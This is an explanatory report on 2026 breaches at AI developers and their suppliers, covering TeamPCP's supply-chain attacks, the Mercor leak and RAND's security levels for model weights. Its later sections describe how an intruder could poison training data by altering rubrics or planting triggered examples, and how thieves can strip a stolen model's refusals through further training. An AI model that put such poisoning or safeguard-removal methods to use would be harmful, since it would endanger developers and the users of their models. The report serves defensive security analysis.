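The repositories also contained OpenAI's signing certificates, the digital keys that mark an app as genuinely OpenAI's. A thief with one of these could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign of that, but the two infected laptops still led to a month of work for the company. It replaced the certificates and gave users of its Mac apps until 12 June to update. It didn't cancel the old Mac certificate immediately, because macOS might then have blocked people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. Instead, it arranged to stop the old certificate from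 being used for new notarisations, a check that downloaded apps must pass or macOS will block them by default.

### Mistral and the disputed 450 repositories

TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more from Mistral. Within days of the attack, it advertised about 450 of the company's repositories on a criminal forum. According to TechRadar, the group described five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning and running models. It asked for $25,000, negotiable, and promised to sell to only one buyer. It invited Mistral to be that buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported at the time that no public evidence confirmed the repositories were genuine.

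Mistral's technical notice and its statements to journalists differ in what they cover. The notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), attributes the incident to one developer's device and reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". It covers only poisoned versions of Mistral's own software kits, which customers use to connect their programs to its models. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they pointed to a file that didn't exist. The Python version worked on Linux and collected credentials from any machine that loaded it.

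Mistral acknowledged to journalists that the criminals had also compromised a system for managing its code. It said that the affected data was not from its core repositories and that the attackers hadn't touched its hosted services, its users' data or its research and testing environments. According to Clubic, a spokesperson told French reporters that the intruders had reached only non-critical repositories.

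The two accounts may be compatible if "global infrastructure" doesn't include the code-management system. But a customer who read only the notice would have learned that Mistral's packages were briefly dangerous without learning that anyone had accessed its repositories.

Mistral has admitted that part of the claim is true, but how much the thieves took and how much it matters are still in dispute. Clubic lists file names from the advertisement. Some appear to refer to internal versions of Mistral's software for running and fine-tuning models, others to products for finance and law, and one, "pfizer-rfp-2025", to a bid for work with the drug company Pfizer. Nothing indicates a breach at Pfizer itself. File names are easy to invent, but the attackers also handed over a sample, which contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. An engineer might fairly call that code non-critical,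 but Mistral's customers might disagree.

Another advertisement, headed "Selling mistral.ai Source Code", appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) observes that the code on sale looks a lot like what leaked in May. If it is the same code, the seller's files could be genuine and Mistral could still be right that nobody has broken in again. It would also mean that TeamPCP's promise of an exclusive sale was worth little.

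### A leak without a thief

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Criminals then used the leak as bait to spread malware, because many people wanted to see the code.

The code was for the assistant that runs on a developer's computer, not the model behind it, whose weights stay on servers. Nobody had broken in, so better defences against poisoned packages wouldn't have helped. Anthropic would have needed to check what went into each release.

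### What stolen code gives a thief

The most useful things in stolen code for an ordinary criminal are credentials, which the company can revoke. The next most useful is probably information about how the company's systems fit together. Criminals who can read the code for billing or data export can search it for flaws and exploit any they find until the company fixes them, which is a reason to take even a non-critical theft seriously. Documents stored with the code may also name customers, whom criminals can then target with convincing fraudulent emails.

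A company's source code doesn't contain its models' weights. TeamPCP's five gigabytes average about 11 megabytes per repository, which is plausible for programs but far too little for a modern model's weights. Even a small model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Much of a company's internal code also won't run outside its systems.

Training code can still reveal algorithmic insights, which could be the most valuable thing in the archive for a competitor. TeamPCP doesn't seem to have expected a competitor to pay much for them, since its $25,000 price works out at about $56 a repository. The price may have been low because the files held few insights, or because the group didn't know how to find a buyer who could recognise them.

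### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Model weights are large, and a company can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. A thief who steals one percent of them can't run the model, and one who tries to copy all of them has to move a lot of data without being detected. These obstacles do little to protect an insight, which is often short enough to say aloud and exists in many places.

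Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, or ways an outsider could obtain an algorithmic insight. These include poisoned packages, but many involve people rather than computers.

The same authors define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each describes the protection a company would probably need against the matching category of attacker on RAND's scale, so ISL3 is meant for criminal syndicates and insiders.

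| Level | What it involves | Burden on the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Security fundamentals and industry best practice | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes, separated networks, checks on suppliers' software | More substantial, but probably achievable in an ordinary company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the company works; may need government help |

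The paper sets out what a company would need to stop a given attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether protecting a particular insight is worth that effort. Its insight levels are meant to be added to adequate protection for the weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

The main principle at every level from ISL2 up is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and machine access only to what the work requires. In OpenAI's incident, for example, the malware could search only the repositories that two employees could open. If every employee had been able to open every repository, those two laptops would have been enough to expose them all. The drawback is that compartments make it slower for researchers to get ideas from one another's work. A company competing to build the best model may decide that it would lose more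 from this than from theft.

### Breaking the chain

The March attacks would have been easiest to stop at the start. If the Trivy team had cancelled all its old credentials together on 1 March, the attackers would have lost the access they used on the 19th. Doing so would have broken every automated task that depended on an old credential until someone supplied a new one, and a team that publishes free software may not have a full list of those tasks. But a few days of broken builds would have done much less harm than the attacks that followed.

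LiteLLM could have protected itself against a poisoned Trivy by pinning, which means requesting one exact copy of a piece of software, identified by a fingerprint of its contents, instead of a version label that someone can move. Pinning also has to cover everything that software downloads. Wiz explains that developers who had pinned a copy of Trivy's GitHub component from before April 2025 got a safe component that could then download a malicious helper. GitHub also offers a setting that makes a published release unchangeable. The Trivy team turned it on in early March, and version 0.35.0, published afterwards, was not hijacked. It is presumably the only one of the 77 labels that the attackers didn't move.

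A pipeline can also keep its scanner away from its publishing token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a new pipeline of this kind, adopted afterwards, with isolated environments and a stricter separation of the release step. The developers stopped publishing for most of a week while they rebuilt the pipeline, and Mandiant investigators checked every recent version against the original code. Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that the foundation's staff reacted more bluntly, agreeing to disable a class of third-party build tools although only a small number of its projects used Trivy's. Projects that relied on the other tools had to replace them or do without.

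LiteLLM's users could also pin their software, which means specifying the exact versions to install. According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice quoting the developers, customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected because it pinned everything it installed. A company that pins versions has to keep them up to date, or it will go on running software with known vulnerabilities.

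A waiting period needs less upkeep. The company sets its computers to refuse any package less than, say, three days old, by which time others will usually have found any malware. The poisoned LiteLLM and Mistral packages were gone within hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out. GitHub and other platforms have since introduced short delays, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group*.

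Waiting has two drawbacks. It delays urgent security fixes too, though a company can make exceptions for those. It also relies on someone else installing the package first. FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack because the malware crashed one of its machines, and if everyone waited three days, discoveries of that kind would come three days later. Security firms reduce this problem by scanning new packages without waiting for a customer to install them, but a delay still protects a company best when others don't have one.

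After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to introduce a minimum package age and tools to check where new packages came from. The two infected devices hadn't yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

Publishers can protect their packages with what PyPI calls Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved pipeline upload to the registry without a stored password. Mistral used it, but GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the poisoned Python release bypassed the normal pipeline and corresponds to nothing in Mistral's repository. Some other credential must still have worked, perhaps one on the infected developer's machine. Closing every other way to publish would have stopped this, but then nobody could have released an urgent fix by hand when the pipeline was down. It wouldn't have protected TanStack, where the attackers took over the approved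 pipeline itself.

Finally, the attack depends on the stolen secret still being valid when the group uses it. A secret that expires after an hour is nearly useless to a group that takes a day to sort through what it stole. Short-lived secrets need a system that constantly issues new ones, and work stops when that system fails. Some keys, such as those used to sign apps, have to last longer. A company can keep these out of its code repositories, on a separate machine that few people can use. Releasing an app then takes longer, but attackers can no longer get the key by infecting a laptop.

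## What was lost when a training-data supplier was attacked?

Mercor, the first company to confirm a breach through LiteLLM, supplies AI developers with training data written by experts. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A theft from Mercor could therefore hurt both the experts and several competing developers.

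### Why a supplier knows so much

Mercor uses AI to screen applicants, interview them and match them with work, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Experts who pass join a customer's project. In this kind of work, they might write a question from their field, a good answer, and a rubric listing what an answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. A rubric for a question about an unpaid tax bill might give three points for the correct deadline and deduct five for citing a law that doesn't exist.

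The developer can train a model to imitate the expert's answers. The developer can also have the model attempt the question many times, score each attempt against the rubric, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rubric matters more than the expert's answer in the second method, because it determines which answers are reinforced.

A developer could hire these experts itself, but it may need forty radiologists for six weeks and then none. A supplier can move them to another customer's project, so it makes sense for rival developers to share a supplier. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* reports that Mercor doesn't tell the experts whose model they are training. Mercor has to know that, and it has to know who the experts are so it can vet and pay them.

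Some of this information passes through ordinary office software. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the possible project tools. A developer may have to explain what it wants in a supplier's Slack channel, even if it keeps its models on closely guarded servers.

Suppliers treat what they know about their customers as a trade secret. In September 2025 Scale AI, a bigger rival of Mercor, sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale accuses Ling of taking more than 100 confidential files, some of them about its strategy for a major customer, and passing them to Mercor. These were Scale's business plans, not a developer's training plans, and no court had ruled on the claim. If Scale is right,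 Ling took the files while changing jobs and didn't have to break in.

### From LiteLLM to the lawsuits

The poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March 2026. Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between that day and 30 March and downloaded data. Hartman relays a report that the intruder got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that connects staff to a company's private network.

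Lapsus$ then claimed the theft on its leak site. On 31 March TechCrunch reported the claim and Mercor's confirmation that it was one of "thousands" of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor did not respond to Nolan's specific questions about Lapsus$. It is still unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. According to one of the later lawsuits, TeamPCP claimed responsibility.

Contractors began suing the next day. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California during April. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, counted at least seven class actions by 23 April. Mercor said it strongly disputed the lawsuits' claims and called them speculative. Meta had suspended its work with Mercor by 4 April, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes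 AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A Meta spokesperson had confirmed the pause by 23 April.

On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation had found that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that no employee data was involved. The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), an official list of breaches, gives the total as 21,677 people (238 of them in Indiana), which is less than 0.5% of Mercor's experts.

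The table separates the thieves' claims from what Mercor has confirmed in public.

| | What Lapsus$ claimed | What Mercor has confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total taken | About 4 TB | The intruder downloaded data; no amount given |
| Source code | 939 GB | Nothing |
| User database | 211 GB | Some experts' sensitive information; no size given |
| Recorded interviews and identity documents | 3 TB | No public breakdown by type; letters told affected experts what the thieves took |
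| Customers' information | No figure; a published sample appeared to include Slack data and internal tickets | "Very limited" impact |

Reports differ even on how much data was allegedly stolen. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* puts it at hundreds of gigabytes. Four terabytes is at least feasible, because moving that much in seven days takes an average of about 55 megabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can carry.

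The thieves' figures also suggest that they didn't take everyone's interview. Nolan equates a terabyte with roughly 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold about 3,000 hours. That is about eight minutes each for 21,677 people, or two seconds each for five million.

The user database is more worrying, because 211 gigabytes is about 42 kilobytes for each of the five million experts, enough for a name, contact details and a work history. Mercor's statement covers only "sensitive information", which its post doesn't define. Many more than 21,677 people may have had data stolen that Mercor didn't count as sensitive.

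One early lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. The lawyers in that case were writing within days of the breach, so the later count is probably more accurate. However, that count presumably comes from Mercor, which has an interest in a low number.

Lapsus$ claimed 939 gigabytes of source code, which looks like too much, given that TeamPCP described its whole haul of about 450 Mistral repositories as five gigabytes. Either Lapsus$ exaggerated or the files include a lot besides code. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, describes them as source code and "internal systems data".

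### The workers

Hausfeld's complaint, which gives the fullest list of what the experts may have lost, alleges that the thieves took recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, and tax and banking information. It also lists screenshots of workers' own devices, which Mercor allegedly collected through the monitoring program Insightful. The public evidence that Mercor held recorded interviews is fairly strong, since Lapsus$'s sample appeared to include two.

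Workers can change their bank accounts and replace their passports, but not their faces or voices. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, said that Mercor had "handed bad actors the keys to creating deepfakes of countless people", according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. He has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, but a criminal who has a recorded interview and a passport scan from the same person is well placed to try to pass an online identity check that requires a face and a document. Doctors and lawyers may be especially attractive targets for impersonation.

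Mercor said in June that it had no evidence of anyone using the data fraudulently. That is only mildly reassuring, because just three months had passed since the attack and victims of identity theft often can't tell which of several breaches was to blame.

The company offered affected experts 24 months of credit monitoring if they enrolled by 1 October 2026. The service alerts them to changes in their credit files, so it could help them detect someone borrowing money in their name, but not a faked video call to a colleague.

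Workers may also have lost income. They are independent contractors who depend on new projects, so Meta's pause presumably left some of them without work. Nobody has published how many people were affected or how much they lost. Any losses would be hard to separate from the job's usual insecurity. Futurism reports that contracts often ended abruptly before the breach, and that in November contractors accused Mercor of firing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower hourly rate. Workers who don't know which developer they are working for also can't easily tell whether a breach is the reason their project stopped.

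### The developers

Training tasks can show what a developer wants its next model to do. Developers have little reason to pay experts for tasks their models already do well, so an order for 2,000 questions on contract law suggests a planned product and a current weakness. The rubrics show what the developer considers a good answer, which may have taken a lot of trial and error to work out.

A competitor could have its own model attempt the stolen tasks, score the answers with the stolen rubrics and train on the results, without paying any experts. It would still need a capable model and a lot of computing power. It probably couldn't learn from the files how the other company's model was designed, or how that company combined this material with its other training data. The plans also lose value once the new model is released, because anyone can then test what it does.

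It is much less certain that such files leaked. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach compromised customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Futurism concludes from the Slack material in the sample that the theft very likely exposed customers' sensitive information. That is too strong, since Slack messages can be about routine matters such as payroll or IT support.

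Mercor says the impact was limited because many customers work on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. That is a good reason to think many of the finished datasets were stored elsewhere, but a weaker reason to think the plans were, because Mercor's staff would have discussed the projects among themselves whichever platform the experts used.

The customers' behaviour is also some evidence, since Mercor gave each one the findings relevant to it. Mercor says that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months". If so, the companies with the most to lose decided that they could accept the leak, or that they needed the experts too much to leave. Teiss, however, reports that Meta has ended its work with Mercor after a security review. The two accounts are consistent only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if one of them is out of date. Teiss doesn't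 quote Meta directly, and Mercor has customers to reassure, so neither account settles what Meta did.

A thief who got several developers' plans could demand money from each developer as well as from Mercor. No such demand has become public.

### The people who use the models

Leaked training material could affect users even if nobody tampers with it. Some rubrics describe which requests a model should refuse, so anyone who reads them learns roughly where the limits are and can look for harmful requests just outside what the model refuses. Developers also keep some questions out of training so they can test their models. If thieves publish those questions, developers may accidentally train later models on them, and customers may choose a model based on misleadingly high scores.

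Corrupted training data would be more serious. An attacker corrupts data by adding or changing examples so that a model learns something harmful, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Stealing a developer's training data does not by itself allow a thief to corrupt it, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The thief still needs a way to get his own material into the data that the developer will use.

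A credential that lets a thief read a database often lets him change it as well, so an intruder with several days inside a supplier could edit answers or rubrics. Rubrics would be the more efficient target, since one altered rubric changes the score of every attempt at that question. He could also take over a real expert's account, or register as a worker with stolen identity documents, and submit bad material as paid work.

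Stolen data would help him with the second approach. Old tasks show what reviewers expect, rubrics show what earns a high score, and project messages may reveal who checks the work and how often. He would know from the list of experts whose accounts to go after.

Even then he would have to get past the supplier's reviewers and the developer's own checks. He would also need enough bad examples, since a single strange answer among many thousands is unlikely to make a difference. A small set that all pair a rare phrase with the same response might have more effect, because nothing else in the data would contradict them. The effect would also have to survive any later training and go unnoticed in testing before release.

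An ordinary criminal has no obvious reason to corrupt a model unless someone pays him to do it or he can exploit the weakness afterwards. Bluffing would be easier. An extortionist could claim to have altered some records and demand money to identify them, and the developer would have to check its data whether or not the claim was true.

There is no publicly known case of thieves using data stolen from a supplier to corrupt a model. That is limited evidence that it hasn't happened, because thieves would try to keep the corruption from being noticed. Mercor describes what the intruder downloaded, but neither its June post nor its letter to experts mentions a search for altered records.

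The leak therefore makes it easier to corrupt training data mainly for someone who can also add or change data. The stolen credentials would have been more useful for this than the stolen files, but only until Mercor replaced the credentials. The files will remain somewhat useful to anyone who can get hired as an expert, at least while developers keep using the same kinds of tasks and rubrics.

Developers can detect changes made to data after delivery by recording a digital fingerprint of each batch when it arrives and checking the batch against it before training. This doesn't reveal changes made before delivery. To find those, a developer would need experts, ideally hired through someone other than the supplier, to recheck a sample of the data the supplier held during the break-in.

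## How hard is it for criminals to steal model weights?

Criminals have at least once stolen a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom for it. A frontier model would be much harder to steal, mainly because its weights are so large. But size protects the weights only if the company limits how fast data can leave every system that holds a copy.

### Thefts and leaks so far

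ITmedia reports that the thieves in the healthcare case, from Google's September 2026 report, also took drug research, corporate data and AI research data. Its account doesn't mention model weights, and neither does Mitchell's or SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* (2026).

"Proprietary model" could mean the weights, the code that defines the model's structure, or both. It probably includes the weights, because SiliconANGLE lists models separately from source code among the things stolen in these cases, and a model without its weights is only a design. But a model built for one organisation's drug research may be hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model, so the case is weak evidence of how well the big developers protect their weights.

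The evidence for a second case is weaker. Paubox's *FulcrumSec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem* concerns an extortion group and a large drug company, but an "ecosystem" might include weights, or only code and data. Lawfare says FulcrumSec started around September 2025 and gets in by simple means, such as exposed credentials, unpatched applications and misconfigured storage. The group claims 25 victims and several terabytes of stolen data. That would average perhaps 100 to 300 gigabytes per victim, which is smaller than a frontier model but more than enough for a specialised one.

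Thieves also reportedly took partly trained models from the inference provider Fireworks.

Neither OpenAI nor Mistral has reported losing weights in the May 2026 attacks, which are the best-documented criminal attacks on large model developers. OpenAI found that the thieves took only credentials, and the Mistral material TeamPCP advertised was code. Criminals may still have stolen a frontier developer's weights in some other attack, since a victim who paid the thieves would probably keep quiet and another might never notice the theft.

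Weights can also leak without a break-in. RAND cites two leaks. A Meta model had appeared online by March 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a Mistral model in January 2024. The headline RAND cites describes the Mistral model as "nearing GPT-4 performance", which may be why RAND counts only one of the two as a definite leak of a leading model.

A developer that gives researchers or customers copies of its model weights has to trust each of them not to pass the weights on. Better defences against intruders don't help, because the recipient already has the file. The developer can reduce the risk by giving out fewer copies. Marking each copy can help it trace a leak afterwards but can't undo the leak.

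### The 38 routes

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, in nine groups. It included a route if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said attackers had used it, even though there was no public evidence of this.

| Group | Routes | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software, from old ones that already have a fix to ones the maker doesn't know about |
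| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of passwords, guesses them or finds them exposed, then widens the access they give |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the encryption or login system, or uses a backdoor in it |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a configuration mistake, a less secure copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks machine-learning software, gets a prompt to run code, or copies the model through its answers |
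| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, taps communications or reads signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Plants a device, reaches a machine in person or takes the site by force |
| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through equipment, code or vendors that the company relies on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or threatens staff, plants a job candidate, or gets leverage over the company itself |

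Some of the 38 attack vectors, such as military takeover, are unrealistic for a criminal gang. But RAND's experts considered only eight to be feasible for states and infeasible for all attackers up to and including criminal syndicates and insiders. That leaves as many as 30 that a criminal might manage.

Many of the 30 are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems through flaws made public between 2010 and 2012, and they reportedly earned $5.9 million. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

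A company also can't make up for a gap in one group by spending more on another. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. An exposed copy of a model's weights would let a thief skip the guarded servers.

### How much of this is guesswork

The feasibility ratings are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. They rated each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each category of attacker, then revised the ratings over several rounds and in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the published score is roughly the middle of their opinions rather than a calculated average.

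The scores estimate whether one operation could carry out one kind of attack on an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he never reaches them. Stealing a frontier developer's weights should be harder, because the developer should have better defenses and the thief would normally need several successes in a row.

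Suppose a theft takes three steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. A single attempt would succeed one time in eight. If ten gangs tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 74 percent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since a company that catches the first gang will probably fix the weakness it exploited. Even with a reliable score for each step, a company couldn't judge how safe its weights are without also knowing how many people were trying to steal them.

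The experts agreed more about criminals than about states, and most about ordinary hacking. Their views varied widely on supply-chain attacks, physical break-ins and the recruitment of staff. The evidence on supply-chain attacks has improved since 2024, because TeamPCP, a group with about a dozen core members, used them to reach the code of two AI developers. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

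### What it takes to stop a syndicate or an insider

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products, multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, logging of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
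| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

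SL2 consists mostly of standard industry best practices and isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore follow the industry's advice in full and still be unable to stop a disgruntled engineer from stealing its model weights.

The most important change at SL3 is to how staff use the weights. Normally, somebody who can open a file can also copy it. Under SL3, a researcher who wants to test a model sends a request to a program, which runs the model and returns the result, so the researcher never handles the file. RAND thinks this is practical because most work on a model doesn't require unrestricted access to read its weights.

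The same arrangement helps against outsiders. A thief who steals the researcher's password can send requests to the program, but he can't download the model unless he finds a flaw in it. This is why RAND wants the program to be simple and to use as little outside code as possible. The arrangement may also ease the dispute about how many people should have access, since fifty researchers who can only send requests are less dangerous than ten who can copy the file.

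Other SL3 measures assume that somebody will get in anyway. They include:

- dedicated devices for work with the weights
- more than one person's approval for sensitive actions
- both automatic and human monitoring of what people do with the weights
- honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch
- regular sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices
- well-funded outside testers who see the design and code, and who also test what an insider could do

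The two layers of security have to be independent, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the other. If the same administrator can switch off both the access rules and the alarms, a gang can get past both layers by bribing that one person.

SL3 also requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, including those that supply hardware and even air conditioners. This is hard to achieve for a developer that uses free packages maintained by a handful of people. Rather than give up such packages entirely, the developer can keep them away from the machines that hold the weights.

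RAND assigned measures to levels partly by rule. If the experts thought syndicates could carry out an attack but less capable attackers could not, RAND put the defences against it in SL3. It then adjusted the lists after further consultation. The lists do not come from trials in which real gangs attacked SL3 companies, and RAND presents them as a guide for security teams, not as a complete standard.

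The experts nearly agreed on SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted to require slightly more and others slightly less. Opinion on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3 would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a level than on which ones contribute most to security, so a company that can't afford them all has no reliable way to tell which to buy first.

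### How long it takes to copy a model

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1.05 terabytes. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so a thief could copy the whole model in about 2.3 hours.

If the company caps the data that can leave the protected system at 1 gigabyte a day (an egress limit), the same theft would take 1,050 days, or almost three years.

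| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1.05 TB | 2.3 hours | 1,050 days |
| The same model, half a byte each | 525 GB | 70 minutes | 525 days |
| 70 billion parameters, one byte each | 70 GB | 9 minutes | 70 days |
| 7 billion parameters, two bytes each | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 14 days |
| A code archive | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 5 days |

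Without a limit, a model's size is hardly an obstacle to theft. The four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor would equal nearly four of these models in about a week.

The limit does very little for code, and its protection of the weights has several weaknesses.

#### Compression and smaller models

A thief may only need a compressed copy of the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one halves the model's size, usually with some loss of quality. To compress the weights before taking them out, he would have to read them and run his own software inside the protected system. SL3's restricted interfaces are meant to prevent this.

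Developers also build smaller models, which are cheaper to run. A thief could copy one with 70 billion parameters in ten weeks under the same limit. Smaller models may need a lower limit than the flagship, but companies are likely to guard them less.

#### Other copies

RAND considers five settings in which a company has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the service it offers to the public, and a partner's premises. Each may hold a complete copy, so securing four of them perfectly won't stop a thief who can get the weights from the fifth.

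A partner's copy of the weights is the hardest for the developer to protect, because the partner controls the machines. The developer can require a similar egress limit by contract, but must rely on the partner to maintain it. However, a partner such as a large cloud company might well protect the weights better than a start-up developer would.

Physical copying avoids the network altogether. An employee who can plug a drive into the right machine doesn't have to wait 1,050 days.

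#### Legitimate traffic

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and could be imposed without much harm to legitimate use. Others thought they wouldn't work and would severely disrupt the service.

Both could be right about different designs. A 500-word answer takes about 3 kilobytes, so 1 gigabyte covers roughly 330,000 answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day needs to send about 300 gigabytes a day. If the company applied a single limit of 300 gigabytes a day to the whole service, a thief could take the 1.05-terabyte model in three and a half days.

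The company could instead divide the service among 1,000 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit of 0.3 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one group would then need 3,500 days to copy the model. He could go faster by taking a different part of the model from each of many groups, but he'd have to break into all of them, and legitimate answers would also count toward each group's limit. This approach works best for text, because images and video need much higher limits.

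Staff also sometimes have to move complete models between data centres, so any limit on data transfers needs exceptions, which a thief could try to exploit.

#### Who can raise the limit

If the limit is a software setting, an administrator can change it, and so can a thief who has the administrator's account or a gang that has bribed him. A limit built into hardware is harder to remove, but RAND doesn't require one until SL4, the level above the one meant for criminals. When collusion is the main worry, there is a case for adopting a hardware limit earlier, at least for the flagship model, because it is one of the few obstacles that a well-placed insider can't remove remotely.

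The experts agreed more readily on another SL4 measure, confidential computing. It uses special processor features to protect data even while the processor is working on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. In mid-2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

### What developers promise, and what outsiders can check

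Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Such policies commit a company to stronger protection as its models become more capable. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies often defined a level of protection by the attackers it should stop, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures.

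A promise to stop "criminal groups" doesn't make clear whether it covers insiders. RAND puts the two in the same category, but a company writing its own policy can separate them. For example, it could include ordinary employees but exclude the engineers who run the servers where the weights are stored. A gang would most like to recruit those engineers, so excluding them would remove much of the promise's value against collusion. A company might still have an honest reason to exclude them, because people who need broad access to do their jobs are very hard to stop, and admitting this is better than claiming a protection that doesn't exist.

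Outsiders can check whether a company pays researchers who report flaws and whether an independent assessor has certified it against a published standard. SL3 includes one such standard, the US government's NIST SP 800-171. If the company publishes its test results, outsiders can also see whether the testers simulated an insider or attacked only from outside.

People outside an AI company can't see how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them or whether the limit on outgoing data works. Companies have good reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. RAND accepts that security teams can't responsibly publish everything, but argues that policymakers and other outsiders still need a way to judge whether a company's measures produce real security.

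Even an accurate description of a company's security policy may not show whether its devices are secure. OpenAI's two infected devices, for example, hadn't yet received the settings that would have protected them. An auditor would have approved of the policy and found the problem only by checking the devices.

A more informative test would be for the company to store a dummy file as large as the real weights, with the same protection, and ask an outside team to steal it. The company could then publish how much of the file the team took in a month, without revealing the team's methods. RAND lists attempts to extract the weights among its security tests, but only from SL4 upwards. A failed attempt would give customers and regulators more evidence than a promise does, though it wouldn't prove that the weights were safe, since a better team might have succeeded.

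### What a criminal could do with the weights

When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can watch their requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. These controls run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a thief who runs the model on his own computers.

The stolen weights include the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can weaken or remove those refusals with some further training. RAND concludes that once a thief has the weights, using the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible".

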